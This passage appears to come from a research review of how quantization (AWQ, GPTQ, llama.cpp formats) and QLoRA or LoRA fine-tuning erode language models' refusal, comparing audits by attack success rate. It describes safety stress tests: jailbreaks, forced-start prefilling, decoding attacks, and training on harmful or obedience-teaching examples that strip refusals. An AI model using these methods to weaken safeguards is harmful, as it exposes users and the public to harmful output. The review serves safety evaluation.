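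| Version of Qwen3-4B | Went along with deception | Fulfilled harmful requests | Followed detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 42.7% | 14.7% | 83.3% |
| 8-bit | 47.0% | 13.3% | 80.3% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 45.3% | 11.0% | 77.7% |
| 4-bit, plain | 53.7% | 19.0% | 82.3% |

Agnihotri and colleagues ran each test once and give no confidence intervals. If the two sets of replies are treated as independent, the interval for the 11-point rise in deception is about 3 to 19 points, so the rise is probably real. The interval for the 4.3-point rise on harmful requests is about −2 to +10, which is too wide to show by itself that refusal weakened. But Kaya ran SORRY-Bench on a different release of Qwen3-4B and found a similar rise of 3.8 points, with an interval of about 2 to 6. A small loss of refusal on this kind of request therefore looks likely, although Kaya's main tests found nothing significant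 for that model. The AWQ copy moved in the opposite direction.

Agnihotri and colleagues also tested a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, which largely broke down at plain 4-bit precision. Its score on programming problems fell from 41.5% to 9.2%, and a simple check for repetition marked 42% of its SORRY-Bench replies as incoherent, compared with 3% for the original. When asked for an insult, for example, it repeated itself about not "insinuating" anyone. The share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 56.7% to 77.6%, which looks far worse than the other results, but mislabelled nonsense could account for the entire rise. Out of 450 replies, the judge counted 94 more as fulfilled than before, while about 175 more were incoherent. Single-letter replies similarly inflated the apparent harm of some fine-tuned models.

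### Differences between 4-bit formats

The number of bits is of little use for predicting how a particular 4-bit copy will behave. AWQ and GPTQ, two popular methods, use calibration text to choose the rounded values. Q4_K_M is a format for llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Kaya made further copies of the two models that had changed at 4 bits and ran the same tests on them.

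| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | Conversion failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Q4_K_M did not significantly change either model's rate. It uses slightly more memory than the default format, but the extra memory does not explain its result for Qwen, because a finer version of the default format that also uses 5 bits per weight still raised Qwen's rate by 4.1 points.

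Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared quantization formats across six models with up to 7 billion parameters. The tests included AdvBench requests and jailbreaks. The table gives the largest change in refusal, up or down, in any model, as scored by a language-model judge.

| Format | Models tested | Largest change in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8 bits) | 4 | 2.6 points |
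| Q6_K (6 bits) | 6 | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M (5 bits) | 6 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M (4 bits) | 6 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S (3 bits) | 6 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K (2 bits) | 6 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ (4 bits) | 5 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ (4 bits) | 6 | 51.4 points |

Within the llama.cpp formats, refusal held steady down to four bits and became less reliable below that. In some models, AWQ and GPTQ damaged refusal much more than even 2-bit rounding did. Kadadekar ran the llama.cpp formats in one program and made the AWQ and GPTQ versions with two others, so these comparisons also involve different software.

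The large losses are hard to attribute to AWQ or GPTQ themselves. Prasad and Pal used AWQ for all their 4-bit models and found most of them no less safe. In Kadadekar's tests of Llama-3.2-3B, refusal fell by 23 points with AWQ and 21 with GPTQ. But in Kaya's tests of the same model, the AWQ version hardly changed and the GPTQ version complied with fewer jailbreaks. Kadadekar also found that refusal in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 fell by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ. When Abbas and colleagues rounded that model to NF4, its refusals on AdvBench fell by 0.4 points.

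Some of these versions may be bad conversions. Kaya's GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B predicted text so poorly that Kaya excluded it from every analysis, and keeping some layers at six bits did not fix the problem. A less damaged conversion might still answer questions but lose its refusals. As Kaya notes, an audit of 66 quantized models by Kharinaev and colleagues also found that no method was consistently the safest.

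### Quality scores as a guide to safety

Kadadekar tested whether the usual check on a quantized model's usefulness can replace a safety test. For every quantized version, Kadadekar compared refusal with three measures of quality, including BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how closely a reply matches a reference answer. A version counted as a hidden danger if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points, or rose, while refusal fell by at least 10.

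Nine of the 45 quantized versions met this definition, and a tenth narrowly missed it. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ. Some examples are below, with changes in points. The refusal figures come from a separate direct score, so they differ somewhat from the judge's figures in the previous table.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
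| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral, 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, which covers the same data, attributes the higher scores of the small Llama versions to degenerate, repetitive output that happened to score well, so the gain in the first row does not mean that the model improved. In those cases the quality score showed neither the general breakdown nor the loss of refusal, though a person reading a few replies might have noticed both. The 3-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral are harder cases because their scores barely changed.

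Kadadekar also checked whether quality and safety were correlated within each model. Higher BERTScores went with more refusal in three models and less refusal in the other three. For each of the 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, the correlation was positive in at least one model and negative in at least one other. Each correlation is based on only a handful of versions of a model, so any single one could be due to chance. Still, a quality score cannot serve as a general safety check if its correlation with safety may change direction from model to model.

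A more sensitive measure of quality was no better at indicating changes in safety behaviour in Kaya's experiments. Kaya measured how much probability each quantized copy gave to the original model's replies to harmless prompts. MXFP4 reduced this probability the most in every model but did not change Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behaviour. Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest reduction of the three models at 4 bits but the largest shift in behaviour. With half the rounding error, its reduction was probably too small for an ordinary quality check to detect, but its jailbreak compliance had already fallen by 5.8 points.

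The same gap appears when developers quantize the key-value cache instead of the weights. This cache holds the keys and values of earlier tokens while a model generates text, and serving programs often store it in fewer bits. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. The number of bits at which refusal collapsed varied by four bits between model families, so they could not name one setting that was safe for all.

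Kadadekar proposes a different warning sign, based on how refusals begin. Versions that had lost many refusals also opened the remaining ones in more varied ways. A score built from four such features flagged all ten dangerous versions and left 23 of the 45 versions in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar tuned the score on those same versions, and computing it requires the model's replies to harmful requests, which one could check directly for refusals.

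### Why the audits disagree

Differences in the strength of models' original safety training explain some of the disagreement. SmolLM3-3B was the weakest of Prasad and Pal's models before quantization and the only one that clearly got worse. The largest loss that Abbas and colleagues found was in SmolLM2-1.7B, from the same family. In their tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 99.8% of the AdvBench requests at 16 bits and about 99% at 4 bits. A sample with many weakly trained models will therefore tend to show more damage than one with mostly robust models. But the original safety training cannot explain why results differ between 4-bit versions of the same Llama model.

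The choice of prompts matters because rounding mainly changes decisions that were already close. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested models on ordinary decisions. Before rounding, one model gave its preferred answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions. Those questions produced 86 to 90% of the changed answers at 4 bits and at least 98% at 8 bits. Blunt requests that a model confidently refuses may therefore show no effect, while jailbreaks or half-begun replies make more of its decisions close. Kaya's Llama changed by 10 points on one set of prompts and not at all on the other.

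Test results for the same model can also differ by behaviour. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that refusal stayed intact as precision fell, while stereotyping in open-ended text got worse. It attributes the difference to safety training, which directly taught models to refuse, leaving a wide margin for quantization error, but never directly taught them to avoid producing stereotypes unprompted.

Even methods labelled "8-bit" behave differently. In Kaya's 8-bit copies, only the weights were rounded, and the rates did not change. Abbas and colleagues used an 8-bit method that also rounds activations, and SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate was 10.2 percentage points higher with it than at 16 bits. When they grouped the prompts differently, only 4% of that model's 8-bit replies stayed the same, compared with 92% at 16 bits, and 35 of the 520 labels changed. The overall rise in refusal was similar for the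 two groupings, at 9.2 and 10.0 points.

Refusal rates can differ more between judging methods than they do from most of the disputed effects of quantization. For the Q4_K_M version of Mistral, Kadadekar's pattern-matching rule and language-model judge gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart. A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first model on 89.9% of 11,470 labels, and its labels kept all ten dangerous versions in the same category. No person checked those labels, so both models could be making the same mistakes, for example on replies that open with a disclaimer and then comply.

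## Safety tests of fine-tuning and quantization together

Fine-tuning and quantization each affect refusal unevenly. Few researchers have applied both to the same model, which is the only way to test whether they worsen each other's effects. In the most detailed of these experiments, Chen and colleagues trained a chat model with QLoRA on harmless conversations and found that its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0.3% to 42.3%. It is harder to establish how much of that rise came from the quantized base.

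### Four methods and three kinds of data

Chen and colleagues quantized the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with four methods. AWQ rounds the weights of a finished model without training it. AQLM also starts from a finished model. It stores short groups of weights as sums of entries from learned tables, then fine-tunes the result. LLM-QAT trains all the weights, while QLoRA trains only an adapter.

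Each method that involves training received one of three datasets:

- benign conversations from UltraChat
- ten "identity-shifting" examples, which contain nothing toxic but teach the model to be absolutely obedient
- ten harmful requests from AdvBench, paired with harmful answers.

The researchers then measured the ASR on AdvBench, using a test prompt that instructed the models to always carry out the user's instructions. For models trained on the identity-shifting examples, they used a stronger prompt demanding absolute obedience, so those scores reflect the test prompt as well as the training. Before any changes to the models, the ASR was 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma. The table gives the results at 4 bits.

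| Model and data | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, benign | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama, identity-shifting | 75.5% | 82.9% | 83.4% |
| Llama, harmful | 77.4% | 71.2% | 85.3% |
| Gemma, benign | 25.3% | 20.7% | 39.4% |
| Gemma, identity-shifting | 69.9% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| Gemma, harmful | 55.4% | 52.9% | 61.3% |

QLoRA had the highest ASR on benign data for both models. On Llama, its ASR was 25 points higher than LLM-QAT's. If each rate comes from all 520 AdvBench requests, the 95% interval for that gap is about ±5 points, so the choice of requests cannot explain it. Chen and colleagues conclude that training all the weights preserves more of the original model's safety than training a few. But QLoRA and LLM-QAT also differ in what they round and when, and their ASRs on identity-shifting data were within half a point of each other.

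Fine-tuning alone, without rounding, could explain LLM-QAT's result on benign data. When Qi and colleagues fully fine-tuned the same Llama model at full precision on three benign datasets, the share of harmful requests it carried out rose to between 12.1% and 18.8%. LLM-QAT's 16.9% falls within that range, although the training data and test requests differed.

None of the full-precision tests of LoRA produced a result comparable to QLoRA's 42.3%. Taraghi and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters on UltraChat, at 16 bits, and found no average loss of safety with LoRA across their datasets and models. They used newer models, a cleaned version of the dataset and a different judge, so the quantized base model is only one of several possible reasons for the difference.

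The amount of benign data is also unclear. Chen and colleagues describe the dataset as ten randomly chosen conversations, but elsewhere they describe one pass through UltraChat_200k, a collection of about 200,000. One pass through the full collection could change the model a great deal, but at the learning rate they list, 0.000005, one pass through ten conversations would barely change an adapter that starts at zero. If they used only ten, nearly all of the 42-point rise would have to come from the rounding or from differences in the test.

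### Usefulness after QLoRA

Chen and colleagues suggest that QLoRA trades safety for greater usefulness and efficiency. They measured usefulness with two benchmarks scored by GPT-4. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers in two-part conversations from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of 805 questions on which GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model.

| Version, at 4 bits unless stated | Llama, AlpacaEval | Gemma, AlpacaEval | Llama, MT-Bench | Gemma, MT-Bench |
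|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 71.4 | 66.5 | 6.65 | 6.25 |
| AWQ | 68.4 | 65.4 | 6.51 | 6.14 |
| AQLM | 66.4 | 61.8 | 6.40 | 6.12 |
| LLM-QAT | 66.5 | 62.9 | 6.71 | 6.28 |
| QLoRA | 63.9 | 59.1 | 6.40 | 6.15 |

These scores do not support a trade-off between usefulness and safety. QLoRA had the lowest AlpacaEval score of the four methods on both models, about 7.4 points below each original. LLM-QAT was more useful than QLoRA on both benchmarks and also safer after benign training. QLoRA needs less memory to train, but this does not improve its answers.

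The 8-bit results support the same conclusion. QLoRA's AlpacaEval score for Llama was 69.5 at 8 bits, 5.6 points higher than at 4 bits and marginally the best of the four methods, while its ASR was 41.7%, almost the same as at 4 bits.

### Scores from eight bits to two

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of bits for Llama, using benign data for the methods that train.

| Method | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
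|---|---|---|---|---|
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 67.3% | 82.0% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 25.4% | 36.9% |
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| AWQ | 10.5% | 17.4% | 29.5% | 38.6% |

QLoRA's ASR fell by only 0.6 points when precision rose from 4 bits to 8, even though that change removes most of the rounding error. On an evenly spaced grid, the 8-bit step is about one eighteenth of the 4-bit step, because 127 steps cover the distance that 7 did. If 4-bit rounding had caused much of the rise from 0.3%, the 8-bit model should have been far safer, so fine-tuning is a likelier cause.

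Rounding below 4 bits clearly reduces safety. QLoRA's attack success rate (ASR) rose by 25 points from 4 bits to 3, and by another 15 from 3 to 2. AQLM and LLM-QAT both lost more safety from 3 bits to 2 than from 4 to 3, although Chen and colleagues write that the increase in ASR slows at the lowest precision for the methods they tested.

Some of the rise in ASR at 2 bits may come from incoherent replies. The main ASR appears to be based on phrase matching, and a rule that checks for refusals counts an incoherent reply as a successful attack. QLoRA had already failed to train at 2 bits on some tasks in the LoftQ experiments. The bit-width comparison includes no usefulness scores, so it doesn't show whether the 3-bit and 2-bit models still worked.

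### AWQ under varied sampling

AWQ complicates the argument that fine-tuning caused the rise. It involves no fine-tuning, but its 4-bit Llama has an ASR of 42.4% in the main results, slightly higher than QLoRA's. Chen and colleagues obtained the AWQ score with a different test, a decoding attack, which varies how the model picks its words. They changed the temperature and two limits on the choice of tokens: top-k, which allows only the k most probable tokens, and top-p, which allows only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. They describe generating 49 replies to each request with these variations and letting GPT-4 select one.

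The original Llama is much less safe under this test than under the ordinary one.

| Sampling setting | Original, 16 bits | AWQ, 8 bits | AWQ, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 35.5% | 37.1% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8% | 29.2% | 30.3% |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1% | 35.9% | 38.2% |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2% | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5% | 33.7% | 35.5% |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1% | 39.1% | 42.4% |

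AWQ's 42.4% is the highest score in the table. The original model scored 25.1% at the same setting, not 0.3%, so AWQ added 17 points there. Its average increase across all six settings was 12 points. In the bit-width comparison, AWQ scored only 17.4% at 4 bits, presumably because that comparison used ordinary sampling, though Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The AWQ replies were harmful and did not just lack refusal phrases. A classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of safety tests, gave 41.5%, compared with 42.4% on the main measure. The paper does not include this check for the models trained with QLoRA.

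The 8-bit copy differs surprisingly little from the 4-bit one. Eight-bit AWQ raised Llama's ASR by 10 points on average, nearly as much as 4-bit AWQ, although its rounding errors should be far smaller. For Gemma, the average rises were 6.0 and 6.2 points. Kaya's 8-bit copies of other models showed no such change. Some other difference between the 16-bit and quantized runs, such as the software or prompt format, may have contributed. If so, it could also have raised QLoRA's scores at both 8 and 4 bits. QLoRA's near-equal scores are then good evidence that 4-bit rounding was not the main cause, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning was.

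### The 16-bit scores in the appendix

The main results don't include a 16-bit model fine-tuned on the same data. An appendix includes results for one fine-tuned on the harmful and identity-shifting examples, but the cell for benign data is blank.

| Model and training data | Fine-tuned at 16 bits | QLoRA, 8 bits | QLoRA, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 10 harmful examples | 50.0% | 83.2% | 85.3% |
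| Llama, 100 harmful examples | 80.3% | 92.1% | 95.7% |
| Llama, identity-shifting, 10 epochs | 68.2% | 76.7% | 83.4% |
| Gemma, 10 harmful examples | 42.3% | 58.9% | 61.3% |
| Gemma, 100 harmful examples | 70.0% | 70.6% | 70.9% |
| Gemma, identity-shifting, 10 epochs | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.6% |

QLoRA has a higher attack success rate (ASR) in every row. With ten harmful examples, the ASR of 4-bit QLoRA exceeds that of 16-bit fine-tuning by 35 points on Llama and 19 on Gemma. With 100 examples, the gaps shrink to 15 points on Llama and 1 on Gemma. The quantized models apparently lost their safety behaviour after fewer examples, while enough harmful data overcame the safety training at any precision.

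These gaps do not measure the interaction between quantization and fine-tuning, because the appendix omits the quantized models' scores before training. Another part of the paper gives an ASR of 23.9% for NF4, QLoRA's usual format, without identifying the model or the test conditions. If this is the missing starting score for Llama, ten harmful examples would have raised the ASR by 61.4 points on the quantized model and 49.7 at 16 bits, an interaction of about 12 points. With 100 examples, the rises would be 71.8 and 80.0, an interaction of about −8. The sign would change because the quantized model started with a higher ASR and was close to 100% after 100 examples.

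Another difficulty is that the 16-bit scores for Llama may come from a different test. A single run on 520 requests cannot produce an ASR of 0.3%, because one success would be 0.2% and two would be 0.4%. One success in 330 gives 0.3%, which is the score Qi and colleagues reported for the same model on their 330 requests. The appendix has seven 16-bit scores for Llama, including the starting score and those for shorter training. All seven match whole numbers of successes out of 330, but three could not come from a single run on 520.

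Chen and colleagues may therefore have taken these scores from the 2023 study, in which Qi and colleagues trained all of Llama's weights. If so, the 16-bit and 4-bit Llama scores would also differ in training method (full fine-tuning versus adapter training), requests and judges. Qi and colleagues did not test Gemma, so its 16-bit scores are presumably new. This makes Gemma the better guide to the effect of quantization, and its gaps between 16 and 4 bits are smaller than Llama's.

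### Disagreements between the text and the tables

Several figures in the written analysis differ from those in the tables. The ones below are all for 4-bit models.

| Result | ASR in the text | ASR in the tables |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-QAT on Llama, 10 harmful examples | 83.7% | 71.2% |
| LLM-QAT on Gemma, 10 harmful examples | 67.5% | 52.9% |
| AQLM on Gemma, 10 harmful examples | 67.3% | 55.4% |
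| AWQ on Llama, temperature 0.95 | 42.4% | 37.1% |
| AWQ on Gemma, temperature 0.95 | 17.9% | 15.2% |

The first two rows affect the claim that training all the weights is safer. According to the tables, LLM-QAT is safer than QLoRA by 14 points on Llama and 8 on Gemma after training on harmful examples. If the figures in the text are used instead, LLM-QAT is safer by less than 2 points on Llama and is less safe than QLoRA on Gemma.

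Some general statements also fit the tables poorly. Chen and colleagues write that quantization-aware training preserves more safety than post-training quantization when the data are benign. LLM-QAT did preserve more than AQLM, by 1.6 points on Llama and 4.6 on Gemma, but QLoRA, which they also count as quantization-aware training, did worse than AQLM on both models. The QLoRA scores after benign training agree closely throughout the paper, so these discrepancies do not cast doubt on the 42.3% figure.

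### Human ratings of quantized models

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, used harder questions and human raters to look for differences between quantization methods. They took an existing set of safety questions and asked GPT-4o to score how likely a model would be to decline each one on ethical grounds. They dropped questions with an average score below 50 out of 100, then removed poor questions from the rest by hand. The resulting dataset, OpenSafetyMini, has 1,067 questions.

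Five linguists rated answers from several versions of Llama 3.1 8B as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or erroneous. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.62. Gemma 2, a larger language model, agreed with the human labels 92% of the time, so Kharinaev and colleagues used it to judge a wider range of models. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of safe answers relative to the original models, which scored 93.1% for Llama and 84.8% for Mistral.

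| Method | Bits | Llama 3.1, 8B | Mistral, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 4 | −3.6 | −1.7 |
| QUIK | 4 | +0.2 | −8.4 |
| QuIP# | 4 | −8.6 | −5.3 |
| AQLM | 2 | −4.0 | −6.9 |
| QuIP# | 2 | −8.8 | −14.7 |

No method was safest in every test. QUIK, which leaves some of the most important weights unrounded, was the safest 4-bit method on Llama and the least safe on Mistral. At 2 bits, AQLM was safer than QuIP# on both models. AQLM also damaged safety far less in Llama 3.1 here than in Llama 2 in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, where its ASR at 2 bits was 40.1%. The two experiments used different models, test questions and judges, so the quantization method alone predicts little about how safe a particular copy is.

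The linguists rated errors, such as gibberish or repeated text, separately from unsafe answers, which helps to interpret losses at very low precision. For the 2-bit QuIP# version of Llama, the share of answers they rated safe fell by 11.8 points, from 90.6% to 78.8%. Unsafe answers accounted for 6.1 of those points and errors for another 5.6.

Kharinaev and colleagues also tested a version of Llama that had its refusals deliberately removed. It gave safe answers 63.3% of the time, 30 percentage points less than the original, but both versions scored 73.9% on a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. A model can therefore lose much of its refusal behaviour and still choose the safe option from a list, so researchers cannot use multiple-choice scores to tell whether fine-tuning or quantization has weakened refusal.

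Kharinaev and colleagues' wider audit covered 66 quantized variants and included fine-tuning methods. Le (2026) reports in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* that the audit found models made with QLoRA or straight-through-estimator training to be particularly unsafe, and some were even less safe than models without safety restrictions. This supports the concern about QLoRA but conflicts with Chen and colleagues' general conclusion that quantization-aware training is safer than post-training quantization. However, QLoRA fine-tunes the model and most post-training methods do not, so a comparison between them measures the effect of training as well as any effect of rounding.

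### A direct comparison with harmful data

Studies have only recently begun to directly compare the safety of LoRA fine-tuning on full-precision and quantized versions of the same model. Le ran a small comparison using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and a version of it quantized with GPTQ. Le fine-tuned both with LoRA on the same kind of data, 1,000 examples of summarising dialogue mixed with 100 harmful examples. Le measured the attack success rate with the HarmBench classifier and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of replies from 1 to 5. Le also measured the quality of the summaries with ROUGE-1, which counts the words they share with reference summaries.

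| Base model | ASR | Harmfulness score | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 89.42% | 4.82 | 41.23 |
| GPTQ | 83.65% | 4.80 | 44.39 |

The quantized model complied with fewer harmful requests and wrote slightly better summaries. The two percentages match 465 and 435 successes out of 520, the number of requests in AdvBench. With 520 requests, the 95% interval for the 5.8-point difference is about 2 to 10 points, which accounts for the choice of requests but not for variation between training runs. Fraser and colleagues found that the random seed alone could change a fine-tuned model's ASR by 9 points, and Le reports only one figure for each model. The result is therefore compatible with no difference between the models, and it gives no sign that quantization made the damage worse.

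Le does not report scores for either model before fine-tuning, so this experiment also lacks part of the four-way comparison. The omission probably matters less here, because the original Llama model's ASR is near zero on requests of this kind. If GPTQ had already raised the ASR before training, fine-tuning added even less to the quantized model than the final scores suggest.

A more serious limit is the harmful training data. Both models ended up complying with more than four in five harmful requests, which left little room for quantization to raise the rate further. The 100 harmful examples also trained the models directly to comply, which ordinary data does not do. Le also describes fine-tuning on the Alpaca instructions, but the published results cover only the dialogue summaries. Those results include two methods that constrain the adapter, which kept the ASR below 1% on both models.

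The appendix by Chen and colleagues has the opposite result for the same Llama model, also with 100 harmful examples.

| Experiment | Fine-tuned at full precision | Fine-tuned on a quantized model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, QLoRA at 4 bits | 80.3% | 95.7% | +15.4 |
| Le, LoRA on a GPTQ model | 89.4% | 83.7% | −5.8 |

Le used LoRA on both models and measured them the same way. The Llama scores from Chen and colleagues may mix results from full fine-tuning and adapter training, and from two sets of requests. Le's smaller experiment is better controlled for this question, even though it tested only one model.

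### The report of greater vulnerability

*Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that fine-tuning weakens safety substantially more in quantized models than in full-precision ones. This is the interaction to expect if the original concern about QLoRA is right. The paper bases the finding on analyses of the models' internal workings and attributes it to quantization error, which it says first shifts the model's safety and then distorts the course of training. The abstract does not specify the attack success rates, models, bit widths or training data.

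The finding could be correct without contradicting Le. A quantized model might lose its refusals sooner under mild training, yet end up no worse than a full-precision model once harmful examples have removed nearly all of them. The Gemma scores from Chen and colleagues follow this pattern: QLoRA was 19 points worse after ten harmful examples and about equal after 100. Another possible explanation is the quantization format, since Le used GPTQ and QLoRA normally uses NF4.

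Benign data would be a more relevant test, because most developers do not train on harmful answers and the ASR would stay well below its maximum. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Le reports how a full-precision LoRA model scores after the same benign training as its quantized counterpart. For Llama 2, if the full-precision ASR were near 42%, the quantized base would have added almost nothing to the damage in QLoRA. If it were near the 12 to 19% that Qi and colleagues found with full fine-tuning, quantization could account for more than half of QLoRA's score.

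## Why refusal may weaken

Refusal depends on a model's weights, which both rounding and fine-tuning change. A short calculation shows how these changes can add up, and when fine-tuning would do more damage to a quantized model than to a full-precision one.

### The refusal margin

Suppose a model either refuses a harmful request or starts to comply. Let the margin m be the natural logarithm of the odds that it refuses. The model complies half the time at m = 0 and 1.8% of the time at m = 4.

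Rounding moves the weights by E, the restored weights minus the originals. Training an adapter moves them by D, which for LoRA is (α/r)BA. Let g be the gradient of m, a list of how much m rises for each unit of increase in each weight. For small changes,

change in m ≈ g·E + g·D + interaction,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The interaction exists because rounding can alter both the gradient and the training. If the quantized model has gradient g′ and its adapter ends up with update D′, the interaction is g′·D′ − g·D.

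The example below uses the five weights and rounding errors from the opening section. The gradients and the adapter's update are invented.

| Original weight | g | E | D | g′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | −10 | +0.03 | +0.06 | −15 |
| −0.35 | 5 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 5 |
| 0.08 | −6 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −6 |
| −0.91 | 5 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 5 |
| 0.27 | 20 | −0.01 | −0.04 | 25 |

Here g·E is −1.0 and g·D is −2.0. If the adapter learns the same update on the quantized model, g′·D is −2.5, so the interaction is −0.5. A model that starts with a margin of 4 then behaves as follows.

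| Version | Margin | Chance of complying |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 1.8% |
| Quantized | 3.0 | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 2.0 | 11.9% |
| Both, without interaction | 1.0 | 26.9% |
| Both, with interaction | 0.5 | 37.8% |

Rounding alone can reduce a model's refusal margin. If the same fine-tuning removes more of that margin from the quantized model than from the original, then rounding and fine-tuning must interact.

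Attack success rates can hide this distinction. Even if quantization and fine-tuning do not interact in the margin, fine-tuning can raise the chance of complying by 10 points at full precision and by 22 points on the quantized model. The curve that converts margins into percentages is steeper in the middle than at the ends, so a model that has already lost some margin shows a larger rise from the same further loss. The extra harmful replies are real either way, but a researcher who wants to know whether quantization makes training itself more destructive should also compare the log-odds of the four rates. This comparison is still approximate because each request has its own margin.

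### Limits on rounding and on training

Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, unless the weight is clipped. In the example, half a step is 0.065 and the absolute values of the entries of g add up to 46, so rounding could remove at most 3.0 from the margin. Many PTQ methods reduce the error further by choosing rounded weights that keep each layer's output close to the original, but they do not take g into account. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) likewise argues that the reconstruction error these methods minimise does not penalise the loss of safety behaviour.

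Ordinary fine-tuning has no comparable limit. With learning rate η and task loss L, one step of plain gradient descent moves the weights by −η∇L and changes the margin by about −η g·∇L. If lowering the task loss also tends to lower the margin, g·∇L is positive and refusal weakens at each step. For example, if g·∇L averages 2 and η is 0.001, a thousand steps remove about 2 from the margin, and two thousand remove about 4. L contains only the error on the training examples, so nothing in it stops this decline. But g·∇L could equally be negative, in which case benign training would strengthen refusal, as it did in some of the LoRA experiments.

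These results follow from the algebra. They do not tell us how large the terms are in a real model.

### Measurements of the rounding term

Kaya's artificial errors give the best evidence that the direction of E matters, since shuffled errors of the same size mostly failed to reproduce the effect of real rounding. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a looser comparison in *Aligned but Fragile*. They either rounded the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model to four bits or added random noise to them, then scored the replies with the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3.

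| Change to the weights | Perplexity | ASR, HarmBench classifier | ASR, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| 4-bit rounding | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% |
| Weaker noise | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Stronger noise | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% |

Rounding raised the ASR by about 10 points with both judges, while the weaker noise raised it by 3 or 4 points despite doing more damage to the model's ability to predict text. This would make sense if the rounding error pointed further against g. However, Liu and colleagues do not report matching the size of the noise to that of the rounding error, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of direction as Kaya's does.

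The noise results also show a limit of the first-order account. The ASR rose at every noise level tested, but the first-order effect of random noise should average zero because the noise is as likely to raise the margin as to lower it. The likely reason is curvature. If safety training has brought the model near a local peak of the margin, large changes to the weights in almost any direction will lower it. Liu and colleagues similarly define a model's fragility as the average rise in its safety-training loss when random noise shifts the weights. The first-order approximation was reasonably accurate for small disturbances, such as Kaya's errors at half and full strength.

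### Refusal in the first few tokens

A small loss of margin between refusing and complying can change a whole reply because the first few words largely determine whether the model refuses. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model began its replies to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made base models with no safety training begin their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma base model.

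Supplying the opening of a reply can also make a safety-trained model comply. The Llama chat model almost never complied with these requests when it generated its own opening. It continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% when given the first forty. Qi and colleagues also compared the predictions of chat and base models at each token of a set of harmful answers, and found that the predictions differed most at the start and much less later on. They attribute this pattern to safety training data, which rarely includes replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. People don't write such examples, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal doesn't generate them.

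Training can quickly undo such shallow refusal behaviour. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The gradients and the changes in the model's predictions were both largest at the first few tokens of the response.

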